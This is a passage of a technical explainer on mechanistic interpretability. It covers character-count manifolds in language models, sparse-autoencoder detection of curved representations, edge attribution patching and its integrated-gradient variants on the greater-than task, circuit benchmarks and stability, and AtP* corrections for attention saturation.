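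Using features alone makes the explanation needlessly complicated, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". If ten features describe the count and ten describe the width, a boundary head has 100 pairs of features to account for. If the count and width are instead treated as positions on curves, a single rotation describes all 100 pairs. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers also used the geometric view to predict, correctly, that there would be more.

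However, finding the curve takes a lot of work, and a researcher has to know which quantity to plot. Knowing this is easy for a character count. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features. Features can also be hard to interpret. Many in this study looked vaguely related to newlines until the researchers plotted their activity against the character count on synthetic text.

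### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on models with public weights, using lines of up to 150 characters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best linear probe (R²) | Layer | Variation in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
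| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

Pythia 410M does far better than the largest GPT-2, which has over a billion parameters. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. In Pythia, the character count becomes clearest in later layers than it does in Haiku, and three dimensions capture most of the curve, compared with six in Haiku.

In the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the 150-character limit of the test. Principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth sequence into waves about as long as the sequence, so this period may reflect the range of counts tested rather than anything in the models. Repeating the test on longer lines could distinguish these explanations. The evidence from Haiku's boundary heads doesn't have this problem, because it compares probes through the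 heads' weights.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by prompting it for sentences of a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 respond more strongly as the sentence approaches its target length, each most active at a different stage. The same heads are used when the model has to infer the length, as when it sees two random strings of equal length and predicts that a third will match them. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. The heads' keys represent the target length along one curve and their queries represent the current position along another, aligned so that the two match best when the position reaches the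 target. The researchers also found the heads active in tables drawn with text characters and in tweets quoted in news articles.

A study of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the curve is only part of the explanation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that deleting three dimensions containing the count's helix in layer 5 made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then fine-tuned the model to move its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks.

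But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Their month-arithmetic experiment had a similar result. Fine-tuning the number circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. The fine-tuning must therefore have improved something outside the dimensions it targeted. The model needs the helix to place line breaks, but making the helix more accurate is not enough to place them well.

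### Finding curves without knowing what to look for

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs they trained spread each curve over many partly redundant features, rather than dividing it neatly among them or using one small set of directions for the whole curve. Reconstructing a curve well took far more features than the curve has dimensions.

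This makes it harder to find curves by grouping features with similar directions, the method that Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle. Two features that span a plane may be perpendicular, and features for distant parts of a curve may also point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by when they are active instead. They set s_i to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets:

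p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j. A strongly positive or strongly negative J can show that two features belong to the same curve. Features with a strongly positive J tend to be active together, as when both span the same plane, while those with a strongly negative J tend to exclude each other, as tiles for different parts of a curve do.

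In a small test on nine features from three known cases (colours, days and temperature), this method separated the groups clearly, while the similarity of the features' directions did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

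Results on colours and political bias suggest that concepts other than numbers can also have such shapes. Activations for colours form a curved surface on which hue and lightness vary, and moving activations between colours smoothly changed the colour names the model predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested a more artificial prompt, which listed arbitrary words in the order of a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving activations along the sheet changed the predicted row but not the column, or the reverse, whereas moving them in a straight line made the predictions jump between distant words. In a small video model of a car in a valley, distances along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with distances between the model's predictions (r = 0.99), while straight-line distances hardly correlated with them (r = 0.06).

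They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make Llama's output move smoothly from one value to another. For days, months and letters, these paths fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For people's ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search did not assume the curve, so this is better evidence for it than steering along a curve the researchers had already fitted. But in every case they knew the order of the values in advance. They have not tested traits such as flattery or the refusal of harmful requests, which have no obvious order.

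Even quantities with an obvious order do not always form neat curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They found tiled, one-dimensional curves only for quantities the model could work out locally from the tokens. Quantities that required combining information across positions or understanding meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count in Haiku does not fit this rule well, because the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to compute it.

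## Edge attribution patching on the greater-than task

The cases so far concerned whether models store each feature as a direction. The second linearity assumption, that one gradient can predict the effect of a patch, fails for other reasons, two of which appear in the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 41, which GPT-2 Small usually does. Researchers use this task to test edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of every connection in a model from a single backward pass. A gradient taken at one point can miss large effects. Averaging gradients over several points gives circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour better, though the scores for individual connections are not clearly more accurate.

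### The task and its edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score GPT-2 Small's answers by the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. For 1741, the metric is

M = [p(42) + … + p(99)] − [p(00) + … + p(41)]

The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, which shifts much of the model's probability to years before 1741. M averages 0.81 on the clean prompts and −0.46 on the corrupted ones.

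Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, and the edge from u to v is u's term in v's input. Patching that edge replaces the term with its value from the corrupted run, while every other component still receives u's clean output. This can show which later component uses a head's output, as well as whether the head matters.

GPT-2 Small has 157 possible sources: the token embeddings, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each head takes separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, while each MLP and the final output take one, for a total of 445 inputs. Connecting every source to every later input gives 32,491 edges. GPT-2 XL has more than 2.2 million. Testing every edge of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompt pairs, at one forward pass per patch, would take over 32 million passes.

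### Scoring every edge at once

Let z be u's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. Patching the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′ − z. If the metric responds linearly to that input, the change in the metric is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥM

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input in the clean run. This is the first-order Taylor expansion behind ordinary attribution patching, applied to one term of v's input.

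The difference z′ − z depends only on u, and the gradient depends only on v. Two forward passes are therefore enough to compute all 157 differences, and one backward pass is enough to compute all 445 gradients. The score of each edge is the dot product of the difference for u and the gradient for v.

A change in u's output can reach the rest of the model only through u's edges, so the scores of those edges add up to u's own attribution score. A head with one strongly helpful edge and one equally harmful edge would score zero as a component, even though the two edges would have large scores of opposite sign.

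### The first comparison with exact patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used these scores to find circuits by keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores. It compared the results with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the metric.

The test covered greater-than, indirect object identification (IOI) and Python docstring completion. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and Syed and colleagues treated these circuits as the right answers. For each method, they plotted the share of the circuit's edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included, then compared the areas under the curves. EAP had the largest area on greater-than and IOI. ACDC did better on docstrings when it used KL divergence, a measure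 of how far the patched model's predictions differ from the original ones.

EAP only approximates patching, yet it surprisingly beat a method that uses exact patching. The researchers found that EAP's scores were not especially accurate on the docstring task, where they explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects (R² = 0.27) and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The researchers concluded from the slope that EAP overestimates the importance of edges by about a factor of two.

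The slope does not establish this, because the weak correlation between the two sets of scores is enough to explain a slope of about a half. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and with that correlation a slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets have almost the same spread.

The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When the researchers gradually moved one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. EAP overestimated the total change because it extended the steep initial slope over the whole range. The researchers also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, and they recommended combining the two.

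### Metrics that start at a minimum

EAP cannot use KL divergence, although the developers of ACDC recommended it for exact patching. If p is the original probability of each next token and q is its probability after the patch, the divergence is

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

This is zero when the patch changes nothing and is never negative. The clean run is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so EAP scores every edge zero.

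Suppose the only possible outcomes are a valid year and an invalid one, and a patch lowers the probability of a valid year from 80% to 50%. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.19, but EAP estimates no change because the divergence has its minimum at the clean run, where its gradient is zero. Near the clean run, the whole effect is in the second-order term, which EAP omits. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics, such as the probability difference M, which do not generally have a minimum at the clean run.

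### Saturation

A suitable metric can still have a misleading gradient. Consider the function

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

The function f rises steeply from x = 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 changes f by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so attribution patching misses about 97% of the effect if x = 1 is the clean value. If the clean value is x = 0, the gradient is 5 and the estimate is about five times the true effect.

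Integrated gradients, a method originally developed to explain which parts of an input matter, averages the gradient along a path between the two values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient over an interval multiplied by its length equals the change in the function. In practice, researchers take the gradient at a few points, and the choice of points matters:

| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated change in f |
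|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.034 |
| x = 0 | 5.000 |
| Both ends | 2.517 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.578 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.953 |
| Exact change | 0.993 |

Five midpoints recover 96% of the change. Five points that include the flat end but leave out the steep end recover only 58%.

The greater-than metric itself can saturate. If the model puts all its probability on two-digit years, the metric is M = tanh(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the log-odds of a valid year. M flattens as the probability of a valid year approaches 0 or 1. Going from the average clean score of 0.81 to the average corrupted score of −0.46 lowers ℓ by about 3.25. The gradient at the clean end predicts that M will fall by 0.56, but it falls by 1.27. Averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps in ℓ predicts a fall of 1.28.

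Other parts of the model can saturate as well, including the softmax that sets attention weights.

### Averaging over blended inputs

Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It works as follows:

1. Take the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Create m blends, in which the clean prompt's share is 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
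3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average these gradients and multiply by the original difference z′ − z for each edge.

With m set to 5, the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the model's predictions on a blend differ from its predictions on the clean prompt. The sampling points are those in the fourth row of the table above, which include the clean end but not the corrupted end.

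EAP-IG blends whole prompts instead of moving each edge separately between its two values. This makes it fast, because one set of runs serves every edge, but its score measures something different from exact patching. Exact patching changes one edge and keeps everything upstream of v clean, while EAP-IG takes its gradient from runs in which every component is partly corrupted.

The product xy from the first section shows how EAP and EAP-IG differ. When x and y arrive along separate edges and both fall from 1 to 0, EAP correctly scores each edge at −1. EAP-IG scores the x edge at −0.6, because it averages the gradient, which is y, over the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With more steps, this score approaches −0.5.

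Blending the whole input divides a joint effect between the edges that produce it, so each score misestimates the effect of patching one edge alone. Unlike EAP's scores, though, the two add up to −1, the true effect of corrupting both edges.

In a real model, the edge scores need not sum to the total change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the proof that integrated gradients for the features of an input do sum to this total. The proof relies on each feature moving in a straight line. The embeddings do this in EAP-IG, but activations deeper in the model generally do not.

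A version by Marks and others interpolates activations instead of embeddings. Changing an early activation alters the later ones, so this version has to process one group of components at a time and needs more compute for deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits were about as good as those from EAP-IG.

### Are the circuits faithful?

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on a clean prompt while corrupting every edge outside the circuit. They defined faithfulness as

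(M with the circuit − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

On greater-than, a circuit with M = 0.62 would be 85% faithful. The researchers aimed for at least 85% faithfulness using only 1 to 2% of the edges. They built each circuit backwards from the output, at each step considering the edges that led into components already in the circuit and adding the one with the largest absolute score. They then removed any components left without inputs.

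These were the results on six tasks in GPT-2 Small:

| Task | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Greater-than | EAP-IG about 10 points above EAP in small circuits |
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 60%, exact patching passes 80% |
| Gender stereotypes in pronouns | All methods pass 80%, exact patching leads in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Countries from capitals | EAP-IG at least 20 points above EAP at every size |
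| Subject–verb agreement | EAP at zero until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Categories, such as "gems" for diamonds | EAP about halfway at 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, many of the heads it selected had no inputs, so the pruning step removed them. When EAP selected 100 or 200 edges, pruning removed all of them.

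EAP-IG may outperform EAP because it estimates the effect of each patch more accurately, but the evidence for this is mixed. Its scores correlated more strongly with exact patching effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task, but its average error was not consistently smaller. Its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's. It did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

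The simpler method of averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted prompts matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement, even though that average is wrong by a factor of 2.5 in the saturation example. Finding a good circuit seems to depend more on not giving an important edge a score near zero than on measuring each effect accurately.

Exact patching is also an imperfect standard for circuits, because it scores edges one at a time and can miss heads that substitute for each other. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced more faithful circuits than exact patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that reduce the model's performance. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's output, so a faithful circuit may still omit components the model uses.

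### Overlap with a known circuit

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered hand-found circuits. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can pass this test and still not work. For each task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. These circuits were 51% faithful on greater-than and 0% faithful on IOI.

A circuit that otherwise contains the right components can fail because one edge is missing, as happens with the connection to the first MLP. Counting shared components weights that edge the same as any other.

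Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. The circuits for categories and for countries have a node overlap of 0.58 (nodes in both circuits divided by nodes in at least one). The category circuit is 61% faithful on the country task, but the country circuit is only 20% faithful on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlate strongly (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common do not work on each other's tasks.

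### A path that avoids flat regions

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked at the gradients that EAP-IG averages along a straight path. For one edge on the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They replaced this path with one that, at each step, moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the corrupted output.

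They then compared circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, or about 800:

| Method | Greater-than faithfulness | Time | IOI faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.3% | 12 s | 56.9% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 97.6% | 44 s | 62.4% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 99.8% | 211 s | 80.1% | 233 s |

EAP-GP improves on EAP by a large margin on IOI, but EAP was already close to the maximum on greater-than. Running EAP-GP for more than five steps sometimes made its circuits worse.

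The paper's explanation for the improvement is less convincing. Flat stretches do not bias integrated gradients, because the function is not changing there. They cause problems only when there are too few sampling points to sample the steep part adequately. Sarpong and Commey's survey also shows that the total along any path depends only on its endpoints if each gradient is multiplied by the step at that point. Zhang and colleagues instead average the gradients along their curved path and multiply by the straight-line difference between its ends. The result is no longer an integral, and favouring steep regions could make the scores too large. EAP-GP is better understood as a way to rank edges than as a more accurate estimate of patching effects.

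### Benchmarks for circuits

Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 and a few familiar tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that also includes Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, but not greater-than. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution patching and its variants, and methods that train a mask over the model's edges.

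The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and reports two scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so zero is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits harmful components can outperform the full model.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition based on this benchmark. These are some of the scores for the two basic methods:

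| Task and model | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Harder science, Llama 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

EAP-IG has the higher CPR in all eleven combinations of task and language model. On CMD, it is better in four, tied in four and worse in three. It is therefore clearly better at finding edges that help the model give the right answer, but not at reproducing the model's behaviour as a whole.

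Small circuits also have little effect on CMD, because it weights each range of circuit sizes by its width. A method whose circuits failed completely with fewer than 2% of the edges and worked perfectly with more would score about 0.02, which is better than either method's score on IOI in GPT-2.

The benchmark includes one small model that researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so the highest-scoring edges can be checked directly against that circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, while the slower version that interpolates activations scored 0.81. This is only one model, but the result fits the view that blending whole inputs does not make the scores of individual edges more accurate.

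The competition entries mostly improved on these methods by combining or filtering their scores. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a trained mask, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They found that 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 had a positive score in some resamples of the data and a negative score in others. Removing such edges improved CPR on the validation data, but it often worsened CMD, which rose from 0.03 to 0.28 on IOI in Qwen 2.5.

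They also replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This gave much higher totals but hardly improved faithfulness. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. If so, a better search cannot help much until the scores improve.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much circuits depend on the choice of prompts and settings. They first patched the edges of GPT-2 Small exactly on individual greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score often exceeded the mean score.

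Some of this variation is expected, since an edge that carries information about the start year should matter more for some years than for others. It would also largely average out in a large dataset. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has an uncertainty of under 2%. The more serious problem is probably at the cut-off, where small changes in score determine which of many edges with similar scores enter the circuit.

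Méloux and colleagues tested this stage by resampling the prompts 100 times and finding a new circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap of 0.80.

Settings can matter even more. The greater-than circuits below all come from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

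| Method and settings | Edges | Overlap with the first circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, summed scores, average activations | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| EAP, summed scores, corrupted activations | 23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, median scores, corrupted activations | 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, but the two have almost the same error. A low error is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is the model's only mechanism for the task, or even its main one.

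The overlap figures may overstate the circuits' instability, because they count crucial and marginal edges equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core could remain while the less important edges change. They recommend reporting how much circuits vary under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Ranking components without corrupted prompts

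Some of this instability comes from the choice of corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score components without one. They use 100 examples of a task, each with five paraphrases, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, they then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A component ranks highly if it has a large share of those directions and if the gradients in its part of the layer point in a consistent direction across examples.

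The rankings were tested by patching the top heads in GPT-2 Small and measuring how quickly performance fell. On six tasks, including greater-than, the results were close to or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. The gains were clearest in the first ten heads on four other tasks.

The method identified two heads, in layers 9 and 10, as specific to comparing numbers. Restoring their contribution raised the score for the right answer by 0.32 on greater-than and 0.40 on a version with prices. The paper also reports a statistically significant fall of 0.50 on IOI, although it describes the effect as confined to the first two tasks.

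This method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges, so it cannot replace EAP for tracing which component uses another's output. Unlike EAP, it needs no corrupted prompt, but it takes all its gradients on ordinary prompts and has no step that corrects for saturation.

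## Attention queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Integrated gradients handles flat regions by sampling more points, wherever they occur. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead looked for the components that attribution patching misses and corrected two causes separately. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the worst misses were attention queries and keys. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly for these components and adds a second correction for effects that nearly cancel. Even under exact patching, tokens that matter together can each have almost no effect alone. A later method, GIM, addresses this problem, which also arises from the softmax.

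### Looking for missed components

Kramár and colleagues scored the query, key, value and output of every attention head as separate components at each token position. In other experiments they scored every MLP neuron at each position. They used noising and measured how much each patch changed the log probability of the correct next token. In one prompt pair, the clean prompt named Barcelona and left its country to be completed, and the other did the same for Beijing. A second pair was an IOI example, and a third was two unrelated passages of ordinary text.

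The researchers then compared each component's rank under attribution patching with its rank under exact patching. Because checking the results with exact patching catches only false positives, they judged each method by how many forward passes it took to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the initial estimates.

### A softmax with almost no gradient

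Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, A and B, and let d be A's attention score minus B's. The softmax gives A the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and the slope of w with respect to A's score is w(1 − w). This slope is largest when both tokens have a weight of 0.5, and it falls towards zero as w approaches 0 or 1.

If d is 6, w is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. Suppose the head copies a value of 1 from A and 0 from B, so that its output equals w, and the metric is that output. If the corrupted key lowers A's score by 12, w drops to 0.002 and the metric falls by 0.995. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 12 × 0.0025, or 0.030.

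| Change in d | Weight on A | Exact effect | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | 0.998 to 0.002 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.002 to 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| 0 to −6 | 0.500 to 0.002 | −0.498 | −1.500 |

In the last row, attribution patching overestimates the effect by a factor of three, which exact patching would quickly reveal. The misses in the first two rows are more dangerous. The second row shows that attribution patching can also miss a key that gets almost no attention on the clean prompt but a lot after the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025, that is about 6, the point at which A and B would have equal weight.

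On the Barcelona prompt, many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed changed at least one attention weight by a large amount when patched. Saturation would produce this pattern.

### Recomputing the attention weights

The repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them:

score = sum over tokens of (new weight − old weight) × gradient of the metric with respect to that weight

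In the first row of the table, A's weight changes by −0.995 and B's by +0.995, and the gradients of the metric with respect to these weights are 1 and 0. The score is therefore −0.995, which is exact because this metric is linear in the weights. In a real model, the method still only approximates the rest of the network.

For queries, Kramár and colleagues simply combine the queries from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, which takes about as much computation as the model's ordinary attention step. Keys need more computation because each key affects the attention of every later token. With T tokens, the obvious method recomputes up to T attention weights for each pair of query and key, so the computation grows with T³.

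A shortcut reduces this to T². When one key changes, the other tokens' weights keep the same proportions to one another, so they can all be calculated from the patched token's new weight. Suppose a query gives three tokens weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a patched key lowers the first weight to 0.20. The other two tokens now share 0.80 in the same three-to-one ratio, so they get 0.60 and 0.20. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

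The correction applies only to the softmax that a query or key feeds directly. If an early neuron matters because it changes a key in a later layer, its score still comes from an ordinary gradient through that later softmax, which may be saturated. Kramár and colleagues also worked out a version for edges that recomputes the softmax for every edge ending in a query or key. This would capture the neuron's effect on the later key, but on a 100-token prompt it needs about 50 times as many multiplications for those edges.

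### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the unembedding matrix reads, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Later layers sometimes undo much of the direct effect. Suppose that patching a neuron changes the metric by +1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers, for a true total of +0.10. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, putting it at −1.00, the estimated total is zero.

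GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, breaks up such cancellations. For each layer in turn, it runs a backward pass in which no gradient flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. A model with L layers gives L estimates for each component. GradDrop adds up their absolute values and divides by L − 1 rather than L, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

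Suppose the model has 36 layers and the neuron's indirect effect runs entirely through layer 30. Dropping layer 30 leaves only the direct effect, which gives an estimate of 1.00. The other 35 estimates are zero. The GradDrop score is therefore 1.00/35, or 0.029. This is well below the true effect of 0.10, but it may raise the neuron high enough in the ranking for exact patching to test it. A neuron with a direct effect of 0.10 and no indirect effect keeps its score of 0.10, because 35 of its 36 estimates are unchanged.

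To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. The three largest misses that GradDrop repaired on the Barcelona prompt had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

A ratio of 12.2 means that the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect. If the two had the same sign, the indirect effect was −11.2 times the total, and an error of about 9% in estimating it would be enough to bring the estimated total to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be about 23%. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled, although two indirect paths could have. Three neurons are not much evidence, but the first two fit the explanation well.

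GradDrop takes the most compute of any part of AtP* because it needs L backward passes. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the compute of (L + 1)/2 passes, or 18.5 for a 36-layer model. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the version for edges, where paths with opposite effects are already separate edges with opposite signs.

### How much the ranking improves

Recomputing the softmax removed many of the worst misses for attention components on the Barcelona prompt, and adding GradDrop gave a smaller further improvement. Recomputing the softmax does not change the scores of MLP neurons, but GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of their largest misses.

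Even plain attribution patching outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, including patching components in random order, patching them in blocks, and repeatedly splitting the most important blocks. It was only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages. The misses mattered much less when the researchers required finding only 90% of the important components instead of all of them, so the misses were a small minority even before verification.

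Averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the need for GradDrop, because a cancellation on one pair often does not occur on the next, but saturation is more persistent. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results concern ranks, not the sizes of the estimated effects, and they come from one family of models. They also depend on measuring true effects by noising. On the IOI prompts, AtP* did noticeably worse when the researchers used denoising instead, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

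### Patching random subsets to find what is left

Neither correction guarantees that AtP* has found every important component. Testing each remaining component individually would take as much computation as exact patching, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components instead. They include each component in a subset with a small probability, such as 1%. If patching raises the loss by 0.52 on average when the subset contains a given neuron, and by 0.50 when it doesn't, the neuron's estimated effect is 0.02.

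Each forward pass provides some information about every component, but the estimates are noisy because the other members of the subset also affect the loss. The researchers therefore use a statistical test to rule out large effects. They set aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranks highest and look for the smallest threshold that, at a chosen level of confidence, exceeds the effect of every remaining component.

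On a single prompt pair with one large remaining miss, the bound came close to the size of that miss fairly early in sampling. On a set of prompts with no large miss, the bound kept falling with more samples. The check takes relatively little compute on a large set of prompts because each sample can use a different prompt pair, while exact verification requires testing all 1,024 components on every pair.

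The estimate is unbiased if the components' effects are additive. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for each component is biased by p times the sum of its interactions. Suppose that patching either of two components alone does nothing, but patching both changes the metric by 1. With p at 1%, each component gets an estimated effect of 0.01. This is close to the true effect of patching one component at a time, which the check was designed to estimate, but the check can't show that the two components matter together.

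### When one token takes over another's weight

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found that attention often creates such pairs, an effect they call attention self-repair. In their simplest example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a patch removes the first token's weight, the softmax shifts it to the second token, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only when a patch removes both tokens' weights.

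The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let s be the attention weights, and let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight. The gradient with respect to token j's attention score is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, g_j − g_k is zero for every pair of them. The terms for the remaining tokens are small because their weights are small.

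A less extreme version shows how this differs from saturation. Let the weights be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, with the same values as before, and suppose that corrupting either of the first two keys lowers that token's attention score by 6. Corrupting both keys together reduces the output by 0.872. These are the scores when each key is considered separately:

| Method | Score for each key | Sum for both keys |
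|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.019 | −0.038 |
| AtP* softmax correction | −0.019 | −0.038 |
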